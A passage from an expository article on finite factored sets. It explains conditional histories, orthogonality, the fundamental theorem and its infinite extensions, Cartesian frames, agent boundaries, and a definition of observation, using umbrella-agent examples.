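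Treating such cases as coincidences is a problem, because probabilities of exactly one half aren't rare in a reasoner's beliefs. Someone with no evidence either way may well assign one half to each possibility. Filan added that a computer can only assign probabilities it can compute, and these are a vanishingly small share of the numbers between zero and one. A theory that sets aside special values might set aside every value a computer could produce.

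If it rains on half of all days and the agent tosses a fair coin, the original four worlds are equally likely, and any two of rain, carrying and matching are independent. But no factored space can make all three pairs orthogonal. Rain and carrying together determine matching, so every factor in the history of matching is also in the history of rain or the history of carrying. Orthogonality would require the history of matching to share no factor with either, so it would be empty, and matching would have only one possible answer. Garrabrant counts this as a major obstacle to using factored spaces to model an agent's beliefs about mathematics, where he expects such even splits to be common. He told Filan that one might add symmetries to the factored space, such as a rule that two factors are interchangeable, but he had not worked out how this would affect the theorems.

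## Conditioning on what is known

An onlooker who learns that it is raining can rule out half of the eight umbrella worlds. In the four that remain, how the agent would respond to dry weather doesn't affect its action, so the action depends on fewer factors. New information can also make factors dependent on each other that were independent before. Garrabrant handles both effects by defining histories relative to an event, which is any set of worlds, such as those in which it rains.

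Suppose we know only that the actual world is in an event C. For a partition X, we look for sets J of factors that meet two conditions:

- J settles X within C. Any two worlds in C that agree on the factors in J are in the same part of X.
- J splits C. This means that C = C_J × C_rest, where C_J contains the combinations of values that C allows for the factors in J, and C_rest contains those it allows for all the other factors. Every combination in C_J can then occur together with every combination in C_rest.

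The history of X given C, written h(X | C), is the smallest set of factors that meets both conditions. If C rules nothing out, h(X | C) is the ordinary history h(X), because every set of factors splits the full set of worlds.

### Two coins that match

Garrabrant and colleagues use two coins to explain the splitting condition. Each coin is a factor, and we learn that the coins match, so either both are heads or both are tails. Either coin's value is now enough to determine how the first coin landed. The set containing only the first coin and the set containing only the second have no factors in common, and the empty set doesn't determine the result, so there is no single smallest set that does.

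Given that the coins match, each coin's history contains both coins, because neither coin splits the event by itself. If we combine the first coin from the world where both land heads with the second coin from the world where both land tails, we get a world where the coins differ, which we have ruled out. Without the splitting condition, each coin's history could contain only that coin. The coins would then count as orthogonal given that they match, even though each one determines the other.

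With the splitting condition, a smallest set always exists. The earlier proof for ordinary histories still works, because when a set of factors splits C, the hybrid worlds we build from it stay inside C. Building a hybrid from a hybrid also shows that if two sets of factors each split C, the set of factors they share splits C too.

### What we can learn about the umbrella

Sorting the factors into blocks makes conditional histories easier to find by hand. A block is a minimal non-empty set of factors that splits the event. Garrabrant proves that every factor belongs to exactly one block. Within the event, blocks work as single factors do in the whole space. A block belongs to h(X | C) exactly when changing its values, and nothing else, can change the answer to X without leaving C.

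The table gives the results for the eight-world model, where w is the weather, and r and d are the agent's responses to rain and to dry weather.

| What we know | Worlds left | Blocks | History of the weather | History of the action | History of r | History of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1–8 | {w}, {r}, {d} | {w} | {w, r, d} | {r} | {d} |
| It rains | 1–4 | {w}, {r}, {d} | empty | {r} | {r} | {d} |
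| The weather is dry | 5–8 | {w}, {r}, {d} | empty | {d} | {r} | {d} |
| The agent carries its umbrella | 1, 2, 5, 7 | {w, r, d} | {w, r, d} | empty | {w, r, d} | {w, r, d} |
| The agent leaves its umbrella | 3, 4, 6, 8 | {w, r, d} | {w, r, d} | empty | {w, r, d} | {w, r, d} |
| The agent gets wet | 3, 4 | {w}, {r}, {d} | empty | empty | empty | {d} |
| The agent does not get wet | 1, 2, 5–8 | {w, r}, {d} | {w, r} | {w, r, d} | {w, r} | {d} |

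If we know that it rains, the history of the action shrinks from three factors to {r}. The history of the weather becomes empty because only one answer is left.

If we know that the agent carries its umbrella, four worlds remain. They include both kinds of weather and three of the four policies, so the weather could be split off only if all 2 × 3 = 6 combinations remained. Neither r nor d can be split off, for the same reason. A set of factors splits an event exactly when the remaining factors do, so no non-empty proper subset of the three factors splits this one. The weather and the policy, which were orthogonal before we knew the action, now have the same history.

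The probabilities from the earlier table show the effect. Given that the agent carries its umbrella, the probability of rain is 87%, and the probability that the agent is disposed to carry the umbrella in dry weather is 17%. If we then learn that the weather is dry, the second probability rises to 100%, since the agent is carrying the umbrella on a dry day. If we instead learn that it rains, the second probability drops to 5%.

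The weather still has no influence on the policy. We can infer one from the other only because we know the action, which depends on both. If an agent reasoning about itself takes its own action as given, it can no longer freely vary its policy while keeping the weather fixed, because some of the resulting worlds contradict the action.

The last row is an intermediate case. If the agent doesn't get wet, it can't have both rained and been an agent that fails to carry the umbrella in rain, so the possible values of w now depend on r. The factor d is unaffected, since the agent's habits on dry days have no bearing on whether it gets wet. A larger set of factors isn't always better. The set {d} settles d and splits the event, but {d, r} doesn't split it, because it separates r from w.

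### Orthogonality given a third question

Two partitions X and Y are orthogonal given a partition Z if, for every part z of Z, the histories h(X | z) and h(Y | z) have no factor in common.

Orthogonality given a partition requires orthogonality given every part of it. Given that it rains, the action is orthogonal to d, because their histories are {r} and {d}. But the action isn't orthogonal to d given the weather, because on a dry day both have the history {d}.

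The condition holds throughout in the example of the agent that looks at the morning clouds to decide whether to carry an umbrella. The clouds have one factor. Rain has two, one for cloudy mornings and one for clear mornings, and so does carrying the umbrella. Without any information, the histories of rain and carrying both include the factor for clouds, so the two aren't orthogonal. Given a cloudy morning, each history contains only its own cloudy-morning factor, and given a clear morning, only its own clear-morning factor. The histories share no factors in either case, so the clouds screen off carrying from rain.

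### The main theorem

Conditional orthogonality is defined without any probabilities. Garrabrant's main result in 2021, which he called the fundamental theorem of finite factored sets, connects it to them:

X and Y are orthogonal given Z if and only if X and Y are independent given Z in every probability distribution that makes the factors independent.

Here "independent given Z" means that, for all parts x, y and z,

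P(x and z) × P(y and z) = P(x and y and z) × P(z).

This is the usual definition, multiplied out so that it also makes sense when z has probability zero. In that case both sides are zero, so the equation holds.

One direction follows from the definitions. Suppose X and Y are orthogonal given Z, fix a part z, and let J be the history of X given z. Since J splits z, the probability of z is a product A × B, where A is the probability that the factors in J have values that z allows, and B is the corresponding probability for the remaining factors. Within z, whether X has the answer x depends only on the factors in J, so P(x and z) = a × B for some number a. The history of Y given z has no factor in J, so P(y and z) = A × b for some number b. For the same reasons, P(x and y and z) = a × b. Both sides of the equation are then a × b × A × B.

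We can check this for the action and d on rainy days. The probability of rain is 0.3. The probability that it rains and the agent carries its umbrella is 0.24. The probability that it rains and the agent would carry its umbrella in dry weather is 0.015, and the probability of all three together is 0.012. Both 0.24 × 0.015 and 0.012 × 0.3 equal 0.0036.

It is much harder to prove the other direction, that if the histories share a factor, some choice of probabilities makes X and Y dependent. Mayer found a neater proof than the original, and Garrabrant and colleagues published it in 2024. It relies on the idea of a relevant factor. A factor is relevant to an event A given C if we can change P(A | C) by changing only the probabilities of that factor's values.

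Suppose that A and B are independent given C in every distribution that makes the factors independent. The proof has three steps.

1. Take two such distributions P and Q, both giving C a positive probability, that differ only in a single factor. Their average also makes the factors independent, so A and B are independent given C under P, under Q and under the average. If we write out the three equations and cancel terms, we get (P(A | C) − Q(A | C)) × (P(B | C) − Q(B | C)) = 0. So no single change to a factor can alter the probabilities of both A and B.
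2. This leaves open whether one change to the factor could alter A's probability and a different change could alter B's. If some change alters A's probability, then so does every sufficiently similar change, and by the first step none of these alters B's. Whether B's probability changes comes down to whether a certain polynomial is zero. A polynomial that is zero throughout a region is zero everywhere, so no change to this factor can alter B's probability.
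3. The factors relevant to A given C are exactly those in the history of A given C. Most of the work in the proof goes into showing that the relevant factors split C.

It follows that the histories of A and B share no factor.

The first step also gives a quick way to show that two things are dependent. Suppose we know that the agent carries its umbrella, and we raise the chance of rain from 30% to 60% without changing the agent's habits. The probability that it is raining rises from 87% to 96%, and the probability that the agent is disposed to carry its umbrella in dry weather falls from 17% to 9%. Changing one factor altered both probabilities, so rain and d must be dependent given the action in at least one distribution.

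The earlier test for orthogonality, which makes small changes to the factors' probabilities, also works when we condition on Z. Independence given Z has to hold only throughout some open set of distributions, meaning a set that contains, along with each distribution, all those close enough to it. This is sufficient because the difference between the two sides of the independence equation is again a polynomial.

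### Variables that determine one another

Unlike the classical theorem for d-separation, this one also covers partitions that are exact functions of others. Adding nodes to the graph is not enough to extend d-separation to these partitions, as Garrabrant and colleagues show with a list of numbers, their mean, and a noisy effect of the mean. For example, a weather station might average the readings of several thermometers and broadcast the average over a noisy radio link. Let X be the list of readings, Y their average, and Z the value a listener hears.

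- X and Z are independent given Y, because once we know the average, the separate readings give no further information about what the listener hears.
- Y and Z are independent given X, because the readings already determine the average, and the broadcast can't add anything.
- Z is not independent of X and Y taken together, since the broadcast does carry information about the temperature.

These three facts violate a rule called the intersection axiom. In its simplest form, the rule is that if Z is separate from X given Y, and from Y given X, then Z is separate from X and Y together. D-separation obeys this rule in every graph, so no graph with just these three nodes can match all three facts. If we draw arrows from X to Y and from Y to Z, we get the first independence but not the second, because Y and Z are neighbours and conditioning on X can't separate them. If we draw arrows from X to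 both Y and Z instead, we get the second but not the first.

Probabilistic independence satisfies the intersection axiom whenever every combination of values has positive probability. When one variable is an exact function of others, some combinations are impossible. For example, if two thermometers read 10 and 20 degrees, the average of their readings can't be 18. Any criterion that handles exact functions correctly must therefore violate the axiom.

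If each thermometer reading has its own factor and the radio noise has another, the readings and the broadcast are orthogonal given the average. Once we know the average, the history of the broadcast contains only the noise factor, and the history of the readings contains only thermometer factors. Without conditioning, the two histories share all the thermometer factors, so the readings and the broadcast are not orthogonal. Once we know the readings, the average has an empty history because the readings determine it.

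Garrabrant proves that a partition is orthogonal to itself given another partition exactly when the other partition is finer. Orthogonality can therefore express that one variable is a function of another, which is possible because histories can be empty.

Conditional orthogonality satisfies most of the other standard rules for reasoning about independence. It also satisfies composition, which ordinary independence violates in the earlier example of the encrypted message. Mayer concludes that if every pair of questions in a collection is orthogonal given Z, then the whole collection is independent given Z in every distribution that makes the factors independent.

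D-separation, with a capital D, is an older extension of d-separation to graphs in which some nodes are functions of their parents. Mayer points out that it doesn't take account of which functions they are. The umbrella model shows how it can therefore miss an orthogonality. Suppose a graph has arrows from w, r and d to the action, and from the weather and the action to getting wet. With nothing known, the path from d through the action to getting wet is unblocked. But the history of getting wet is only {w, r}, so getting wet is orthogonal to d.

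Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a factored space can exactly match the independences among a distribution's variables whenever a graph can, and also in some cases where no graph can.

### Infinitely many factors

The models so far have finitely many worlds, which limits what they can represent. An agent that never stops acting has infinitely many possible sequences of actions, and Garrabrant wants infinite models partly to represent continuous time.

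The easier case has infinitely many worlds but only finitely many factors. A smallest set of factors still exists, and Garrabrant conjectured that the main theorem holds too. According to *Countably Factored Spaces*, a post by the pseudonymous Diffractor, Filan has proved all the results of the finite theory for countable sets of worlds, meaning sets whose worlds can be numbered first, second and so on.

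With infinitely many factors, the theorem can fail. Garrabrant's example uses infinite strings of bits, with one factor for each bit, and the questions "Is every bit zero?" and "Is every bit one?". Both questions depend on every bit, so it seems they shouldn't be orthogonal, yet they are independent in every distribution that makes the bits independent. If the string has any chance of being all zeros, the chance of a one must shrink towards zero along the string, so the string has no chance of being all ones. At least one of the questions therefore has a certain answer, which makes it independent of everything. With only ten bits, the questions can be dependent. If each bit is a fair coin toss, the all-zeros and all-ones strings each have probability 1/1,024, and finding one rules out the other.

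The earlier question of whether a string contains only finitely many ones causes a different problem. If we define the history as the intersection of all the settling sets, this question has an empty history. It is then orthogonal to itself, although it has two possible answers.

Garrabrant suspected that this might be a virtue. By Kolmogorov's zero–one law, if the bits are independent, any event that is unaffected by changing finitely many of them has probability zero or one, and is therefore independent of itself. Even so, he preferred to merge the factors into finitely many groups and then apply the finite definitions. He conjectured that this approach, unlike the simple definition, would preserve the standard rules for reasoning about independence.

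Diffractor keeps the simple definition but restricts the questions one may ask. The set of worlds must be a compact metric space. Roughly, this is a space with distances that has no points missing at its limits and that finitely many patches can cover, however small the patches. Infinite bit strings form such a space if two strings count as close when they agree on a long initial stretch. A partition is permitted if, when we treat each part as a single point of a new space, any two of these points remain distinguishable. In particular, each part must contain the limit of every convergent sequence of its points.

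The question about finitely many ones fails this test. The strings 1000…, 1100…, 1110…, … each contain finitely many ones, but they approach the string of all ones, which does not. In this space, a yes-or-no question passes only if a finite number of bits settles it, so "Is every bit zero?" fails too. A question with infinitely many answers can still depend on every bit, such as "Which number between 0 and 1 has these binary digits?".

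Under these restrictions, histories exist even with infinitely many factors. Suppose we have a shrinking sequence of sets of factors, and each set settles X and splits the event. For any two worlds in the event, the hybrids built from these sets approach the hybrid built from the factors common to all of them. Because each part contains its limits, this last hybrid is in the same part as the others. The standard rules also still hold. However, Diffractor could prove only that orthogonality implies independence. The original proof of the converse uses polynomials, which here become uncountable sums of infinite products, and the post leaves the converse open.

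Mayer proved both directions for any number of factors, using the histories mentioned earlier, which ignore differences that have probability zero under a reference distribution. The reference must make the factors independent, and the theorem covers only distributions that also make them independent and assign probability zero to the same events as the reference. For the bit strings, under any such reference, at least one of the questions "Is every bit zero?" and "Is every bit one?" has the answer "no" with probability one, so its history is empty. The two questions are therefore orthogonal, contrary to Garrabrant's intuition, and the theorem holds in this example.

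In this version, the history of X given Z assigns each world a set of factors that depends only on the answer to Z. In the umbrella model, the history of the action given the weather is {r} in the rainy worlds and {d} in the dry ones.

The splitting condition also has to change. In a finite model, it depends only on the shape of the event. Mayer instead requires the chosen factors to be independent of the others given Z, and proves that this only needs to be checked under the reference distribution. A counterexample shows why shape isn't enough. It has two factors, each a random point on one of two unit intervals, "left" or "right". A third variable, Z, sorts the worlds so that, over a large region, each value of Z leaves exactly four possibilities. These form a two-by-two grid, with one left and one right point for each factor, so each factor splits off from the other by the finite test.

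But Z shrinks the region where both points are on the right more than it shrinks the other three. With the constants in Mayer's illustration, the four possibilities have weights 1, 1, 1 and 15/16. Given Z, each factor is then on the left with probability 32/63, or about 0.508, and both are on the left with probability 16/63, or about 0.2540. If the factors were independent, the probability that both are on the left would be (32/63)², or about 0.2580. The difference is small, but it makes the factors dependent given Z, even though every event that Z leaves has the shape of a product.

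The same example shows that we can't avoid choosing a reference distribution. If the reference puts equal weight on the four points of a single grid, the first factor does split off. So no single definition of history could be right for every reference.

This is a drawback for a theory of agents. In the five-and-ten problem, the trouble starts when an agent assigns probability zero to one of its own actions. Finite histories still cover such actions, because they depend on which worlds are in the model, not on how likely those worlds are. Mayer's histories leave out anything with probability zero under the reference, so a modeller has to choose a reference that gives positive probability to every action the agent might consider.

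Continuous time also remains difficult. A commenter on Diffractor's post observed that countably many factors already allow something like it, if the variables are ordered so that there is always another between any two. Mayer expects the theory to extend to chains of variables in discrete time, where each variable depends on earlier ones. In a continuous process, one can't change the probabilities for one stretch of time independently of the rest, and Mayer leaves open how to define histories in that case.

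## Placing the line between agent and environment

A Cartesian frame is a table that combines an agent's options with the possible states of its environment. Garrabrant and colleagues (2021) define a frame over a set of outcomes W as a triple (A, E, ·), where A is the agent's set of options, E is the environment's set of states, and · is a function that maps each pair of an option and a state to an outcome in W.

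If the agent sees the weather before it decides about its umbrella, its options are its four policies. Garrabrant uses this example in slides from 2020. In the version below, the numbers refer to the eight worlds of the earlier model.

| Policy | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry | carry-rain (1) | carry-dry (5) |
| Carry only in rain | carry-rain (2) | leave-dry (6) |
| Carry only in dry weather | leave-rain (3) | carry-dry (7) |
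| Never carry | leave-rain (4) | leave-dry (8) |

Each column is a function from the agent's options to outcomes. Emmy, the embedded agent, had no such function. A frame supplies one by assuming that we can change the row while the column stays fixed.

A frame also determines what the agent can bring about. The agent can ensure a property if every outcome in some row has it, and can prevent the property if no outcome in some row has it. It controls the property if it can do both. In the umbrella frame, the agent controls whether it carries the umbrella and whether the umbrella matches the weather. It can prevent getting wet but can't ensure it, because it stays dry in dry weather whatever its policy. An agent that couldn't see the weather would have only the first and last rows, so it would control carrying but not matching.

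In another example from the slides, a meteor may strike before the agent is born. This adds a third column with the same outcome in every row, so the agent controls nothing. Any property it can ensure must hold if the meteor strikes, so the agent cannot also prevent it. The agent can still ensure that it carries its umbrella unless a meteor strikes.

### A frame as a space with two factors

The eight cells of the umbrella table are the eight worlds, and the rows and columns are the values of two factors, policy and weather. The entries correspond to a coarser partition, which groups world 1 with 2, 3 with 4, 5 with 7, and 6 with 8. This outcome partition, W, includes everything about the world that the agent cares about.

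A factored space with two factors, together with a function from its worlds to outcomes, is a Cartesian frame, except that the space doesn't record which factor is the agent. Conversely, any finite frame with at least two rows and two columns gives a factored space with one world per cell. An agent with a single option can't be a factor, because a factor needs at least two parts.

Little is lost with the label, because the two sides of a frame have the same formal role. Swapping the rows and columns gives another valid frame, which Garrabrant and colleagues call the dual. In the dual of the umbrella frame, the weather is the "agent" and controls whether it rains. Neither table is mathematically privileged, so the reason for calling the policy an agent and the weather an environment has to come from outside the mathematics.

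If we split the policy into its two responses, r and d, we have three factors and three ways to divide them into two groups. One separates the policy from the weather. Another puts d in the environment, which leaves a smaller agent that decides only what to do in rain.

### What the table takes for granted

A frame can have any two sets as its rows and columns. This allows a table with the rows "carry" and "leave" and the columns "rain" and "dry" even for an agent that looks out of the window before choosing. Such a table repeats the earlier mistake of treating the action as a factor. The action's history reveals this mistake, but the frame does not.

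Garrabrant's dissatisfaction with frames was essentially about the product A × E. He told Filan that he could think of the function from A × E to W as a relation with the extra condition that each pair of an option and a state has exactly one outcome. He wanted to describe the product in the same way, and his search for the right conditions led to his interest in orthogonality.

This moves the assumption of independence into the choice of factors, which the modeller still has to make. But we can now check a line between agent and environment by comparing histories, and one set of factors can support several such lines.

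Garrabrant also wanted to derive time, and he concluded that frames mostly fail at this. *Time in Cartesian Frames* gives an example in which Yosef chooses the first and third digits of a three-digit binary number, and sees the second digit before he chooses the third. He has eight options, since he can combine either value of the first digit with any of four responses to the second. He can use the second digit to choose the third but not to choose the first, so the second digit isn't simply something he observes.

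The post handles this by "externalising" the first digit, or moving it to the environment's side. The remaining agent can observe the second digit. Although this agent controls less than Yosef did, it has sixteen options, because it needs one of the four responses for each value of the first digit.

A factored space can represent the same situation with six factors. Two are the first two digits, and the other four are Yosef's responses, one to each combination of those digits. Each of the sixteen options is one combination of values for these four factors. The history of the third digit contains all six factors, so the first two digits are both strictly before it in structural time, and we don't need a new table for each moment.

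### Dividing objects and factoring states

It is natural to draw a line around an agent by sorting objects, so that some atoms belong to the agent and the rest to the environment. In *Boundaries vs Frames* (2022), Garrabrant contrasts this with factoring the states of the world. Suppose the world consists of a set R of objects, each with its own possible states, and S is the set of all ways to assign a state to every object. We can then separate agent from environment in two ways:

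- R = a ⊔ e, where a contains the agent's objects and e contains all the others
- S = A × E, where A contains the agent's possible states and E contains the environment's

The post calls the first a boundary and the second a frame.

Every division of objects into an agent a and an environment e gives a factorisation of states into A and E, where A is the set of all ways to assign states to the objects in a, and E is the set of all ways to assign states to the objects in e. But some factorisations don't come from any division of objects. If the objects are two bits, the only way to divide them is to put one bit on each side. The first bit and the exclusive-or of the two bits also form a factorisation, since all four combinations of their values are possible and each combination determines both bits. This factorisation doesn't match any division of the objects, because no group of objects has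 the exclusive-or as its state.

The gap grows quickly with the number of objects. We can divide three bits into two groups in three ways, but their eight states have 840 factorisations into a factor with two values and a factor with four.

If the objects in the umbrella example are the weather and the umbrella, whether they match is an exclusive-or of their states. For the agent that does the wrong thing on 10% of days, whatever the weather, carrying the umbrella depends on the rain, but its mistakes don't. To vary this agent's part separately from the weather, we have to vary its mistakes, which aren't the state of any object in the model.

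Garrabrant prefers to start from states mainly because nobody gives us the right list of objects. The physical world provides a list that works fairly well for animals and countries, but not for genes, memes or algorithms. Copies of a gene are made of different atoms in every body, and the same algorithm can run on very different machines. He expects such "informational organisms" to become more powerful relative to physical ones. He also considers a physical organism a hard case if its environment is predicting it.

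For example, suppose two machines run the same program, and each reports the program's output p unless it makes an error. The errors, n₁ and n₂, are independent of p and of each other. The histories of the two reports are then {p, n₁} and {p, n₂}. Because both histories contain p, we can't always change one report while holding the other fixed, so a line around one machine separates agent from environment poorly. A line around p is better because p is orthogonal to both errors, but it doesn't enclose any particular piece of hardware.

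Garrabrant also argues that picking out the basic objects is rather like drawing boundaries on a smaller scale, so a theory that starts with objects assumes part of the solution. He admits that this argument is weaker than it sounds, since factoring the states into objects differs in kind from grouping the objects. He had also come to doubt that a single factorisation underlies all the useful frames.

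### Thick boundaries

We could count a cell's membrane as part of the cell or as part of its surroundings. Garrabrant counts such a region as both, so the inside and the outside overlap, and their overlap is a thick boundary. For states instead of objects, the corresponding condition is that the inside and the outside are orthogonal given the boundary.

Suppose a factored space has three factors, a, b and e. The inside is the common refinement of a and b, and the outside is the common refinement of b and e. Their histories, {a, b} and {b, e}, share b, so the inside and outside aren't orthogonal. Once we know the value of b, the histories shrink to {a} and {e}, so b screens off the inside from the outside.

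If each factor has two values, there are eight worlds. The inside and the outside have four states each, but only eight of the sixteen pairs have the same value of b on both sides. The set of worlds is therefore a sum of products, with one product for each value of the boundary: 8 = (2 × 2) + (2 × 2). Garrabrant gives a formula of this shape for a continuous example and says it should bring conditional orthogonality to mind. Having this shape is necessary for conditional orthogonality but not sufficient, because the formula only describes which combinations are possible. The weather and the umbrella agent's action, for example, can occur in all four combinations but aren't orthogonal.

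The boundary doesn't have to be a factor. The umbrella model with a possible leak has four factors: w, r, d and the leak. Let the inside include the policy, the weather and the action, and the outside include the weather, the action, the leak and whether the agent gets wet. The overlap is the weather and the action, which are what the agent sees and does.

If we know that it rains and that the agent carries its umbrella, then r is settled, so the history of the inside is {d} and the history of the outside is {leak}. In the other three combinations of weather and action, the inside again depends only on the response the agent didn't use, and the outside only on the leak. So the weather and the action together screen off the inside from the outside.

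We need to know both the weather and the action. If we know only that it rains, r still affects both the policy and whether the agent gets wet. If we know only the action, the weather is evidence about the policy.

Garrabrant connects boundaries with privacy and free will. A boundary keeps information about the inside from getting out and keeps the outside from controlling the inside. In the umbrella model, an onlooker who knows everything outside the boundary still can't tell how the agent would have acted in the other kind of weather.

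He also suggests that the history of an agent's development might be part of its boundary. In the earlier case, where a wet climate has taught the agent to carry umbrellas, the weather and the action no longer screen off the policy from the climate. We could restore the separation by adding the climate to the boundary.

### Critch's account of living systems

*Boundaries vs Frames* was partly a response to a series of posts by Andrew Critch. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), Critch defines a living system as a part of the world with an interior, called the viscera, and a boundary that approximately separates the viscera from everything else. The boundary has active features, which direct influence outwards, and passive features, which direct it inwards. Together, the boundary and the viscera make decisions that maintain this arrangement.

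Critch models the world as a series of states, each depending only on the one before. Each state has four components: the viscera V, the active boundary A, the passive boundary P and the environment E. Critch calls the boundary an "approximate directed Markov blanket". A Markov blanket is a set of variables that makes the inside independent of the outside once we know their values. This one is directed because it has separate channels for inward and outward influence, and approximate because some influence bypasses those channels in real boundaries.

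Two quantities measure the leaks at each time step t:

infiltration = Mut((V_{t+1}, A_{t+1}); E_t | V_t, A_t, P_t)

exfiltration = Mut((P_{t+1}, E_{t+1}); V_t | A_t, P_t, E_t)

Here Mut(X; Y | Z) is conditional mutual information, the average amount by which learning Y reduces our uncertainty about X when we already know Z. We can get a figure for a whole period by taking the average or the maximum over its time steps.

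Suppose the agent has decided to carry its umbrella, but on half of all days an unforeseeable gust blows it away. The environment then affects the action without going through the agent's perceptions, and infiltration on that step is one bit. An interviewer who reads a job applicant's source code causes exfiltration, because information leaves the applicant by a route other than its actions.

A decision rule, in Critch's sense, predicts the next state of the viscera and the active boundary from V, A and P, without using E. Such a rule can be perfectly accurate only if infiltration is zero. The system survives as a decision-maker as long as its choices keep the rule roughly accurate. Critch uses decision rules to distinguish crossing a boundary from violating it. Two paramecia that open up to exchange DNA, each following its own decision rule, cross each other's boundaries without violating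 them.

Critch notes that the account resembles a Cartesian frame extended through time, with the "agent" subdivided into viscera and boundary. At any one moment, V, A, P and E factorise the world's possible states, but they aren't factors of the set of whole histories, because each depends on what happened earlier. The umbrella agent's action was not a factor for the same reason. To model a living system over time, we would need factors for its responses at each step.

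In a comment on *Boundaries vs Frames*, Critch objected to reserving the word "boundary" for divisions of objects. Critch wanted it to cover social boundaries too, which are often hard to describe in terms of particles, and noted that Garrabrant was using four words (partition, boundary, factorisation and frame) for two things. Critch proposed calling b a "boundary part" when dividing the objects as v ⊔ b ⊔ e, and B a "boundary factor" when factoring the states as V × B × E. Garrabrant agreed and said he would mostly use "boundary" for both, though he didn't plan to rename Cartesian frames.

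### Boundaries that move

In *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, Abram Demski presents an objection by Sam Eisenstat to using Markov blankets to mark the boundary between agent and environment. A blanket is usually a set of nodes in a causal graph. If each node describes a small region of space, and a grasshopper might hop left or right, then no fixed set of nodes is the grasshopper's surface in both cases.

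Demski later added that the argument unnecessarily assumed the blanket has to fit a causal model. One can instead use more general variables, such as the temperature of the skin, wherever it is. But in the discussion of the post, Demski agreed that such variables don't reveal where the skin is, and worried that giving up the causal model might also mean giving up useful properties of the blanket.

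Factored spaces can represent this kind of variable easily, because "What is happening at the grasshopper's surface?" is a partition of the worlds even though no fixed group of objects corresponds to it. The answer would have to include where the surface is, because otherwise the inside and the outside would each still carry information about the grasshopper's position, and the boundary wouldn't screen off one from the other. The theory doesn't pick out this partition, so the modeller has to propose and check it.

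Demski was once more pessimistic. In an exchange quoted in *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, he said that neither Cartesian frames nor finite factored sets gave him the mathematical definition he wanted of trying not to violate another agent's boundary, though he saw no fundamental reason why one couldn't exist. The interviewer later removed the criticism from the original post because Demski had changed his mind about it.

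*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues, argues that writers on Karl Friston's free energy principle, a theory of living systems, confuse the Markov blanket as a tool for making inferences with the physical boundary between an agent and its environment. The same confusion can arise with factored spaces, because which variables screen off which others depends on the factors the modeller has chosen.

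### The missing direction

If a boundary screens off the inside from the outside, it also screens off the outside from the inside. Garrabrant had been thinking about boundaries in this symmetric way. In a comment on Critch's post, he said that its arrows had shown him how important a mistake this was, and that finite factored sets couldn't yet handle the direction in which information flows. In a comment on his own post, he said that the theory cannot represent "the direction of entanglement".

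In the model with factors a, b and e, b could be the view through the agent's window, which brings information in, or a notice the agent hangs on its door, which sends information out. The factors, histories and orthogonality relations are the same in both cases.

Structural time sometimes gives a direction of influence. In the umbrella model, the weather is strictly before the action, as we would expect if the environment influences the agent. But in the model with a, b and e, the boundary is before both the inside and the outside, neither of which is before the other. With exact copies, such as the prediction and the choice in Newcomb's problem, structural time gives no direction. The model is the same whether the predictor has read the agent's mind or the agent is following the predictor's orders. This is a drawback of Garrabrant's view that variables are nothing beyond their information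 content.

Adding the direction may take more than labelling parts of the boundary active or passive. Garrabrant doubted that a boundary divides neatly into such parts, because each side might control some of it and other parts might be controlled by neither. Critch suggested assigning each feature to the side with more control over it, as measured by the Shapley value. This rule from game theory divides credit by averaging what each contributor adds over all the orders in which the contributors could join.

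We can apply this to the umbrella model by measuring control in bits. With the earlier probabilities, our uncertainty about the action is about 0.85 bits, of which the Shapley value assigns 0.56 to the weather and 0.29 to the policy. The weather's share is larger because this agent responds so reliably to it, so the action would belong to the passive boundary. This result depends on treating the day as a single step. In Critch's step-by-step model, what the agent has seen is already in its viscera by the time it acts, so the viscera could be assigned the larger share instead.

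### Assuming the boundary from the start

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* takes the boundary as given. Its models have environmental states, observations, internal states and actions, connected by four maps. In the umbrella example, the weather determines what the agent sees through the window, what it sees changes its internal state, its internal state determines its action, and its action affects the environment. Each map has an input and an output, so the models include a direction, which factored spaces lack.

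The assumed boundary also lets us classify agents by what they value. One agent might want to be dry, another to see a dry sleeve, a third to feel content, and a fourth just to carry an umbrella. We usually can't tell such agents apart by watching them, since different types of preferences can produce the same behaviour. The classification is about how an agent represents its situation, so it depends on where the agent places the boundary between itself and its environment.

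The post acknowledges this weakness, because such boundaries are "part of the map, not the territory", and it isn't clear what an agent would do when it discovered this. If it began to think of itself as the whole universe, its preferences about its internal states would become preferences about the environment. It might also come to see "become a different type of agent" as another available action. The post doesn't expect the discovery to destroy an agent's ability to act, since people kept acting after learning that they consist of atoms.

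## Testing what an agent observes

The umbrella model has factors for the weather, w, and for the agent's responses to rain, r, and to dry weather, d, but none for perception. We say that the agent sees the weather only because its action depends on r when it rains and on d when it doesn't. Garrabrant turned this pattern into a definition of observation in his 2021 paper, in a closing part that he describes as much more speculative than the rest.

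Let A be a partition whose parts are the agent's options, let E be an event, and let W be the outcome partition, which holds everything the agent cares about. Then A observes E with respect to W if:

1. A is orthogonal to the question of whether E holds, and
2. A is orthogonal to W given that E fails, meaning that their histories share no factor once we know that E fails.

The first condition means that the agent's choice can't affect whether E holds. The second means that if E fails, the choice makes no difference to anything the agent cares about. An agent that meets both conditions can safely assume E when it chooses, because the assumption does no harm if it is false. For the same reason, someone writing a notice that begins "In case of fire" can assume there is a fire.

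In the umbrella example, let W record the weather and whether the agent carries its umbrella. The response r is orthogonal to the weather. If the weather is dry, the action depends only on d, so the history of W is {d} and r is orthogonal to W. Therefore r observes rain, and by the same reasoning d observes dry weather. Observing E doesn't require E to hold, so r observes rain even on a dry day. But r doesn't observe dry weather, because r affects the action when it rains.

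The agent's action observes neither, because the action's history includes the weather. The policy, which combines r and d, meets the first condition but not the second, because on a dry day it still affects whether the agent carries its umbrella, through d.

### Observing the answer to a question

Garrabrant also defines what it means to observe a partition X, so that a whole policy can observe something when each of its responses does. For A to observe X, A must be orthogonal to X and must split into pieces, one for each part of X, that together are equivalent to A. Each piece must be orthogonal to W given that its part of X is not the true one. The policy splits into r, the response to rain, and d, the response to dry weather, so it observes the weather.

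We can't split a policy this way if it is a single factor. Any piece of it with more than one value has the whole factor as its history, and so does W once we know the weather. An agent that can't see the weather also fails, because its only factor is whether it carries the umbrella, and this affects W whether or not it rains.

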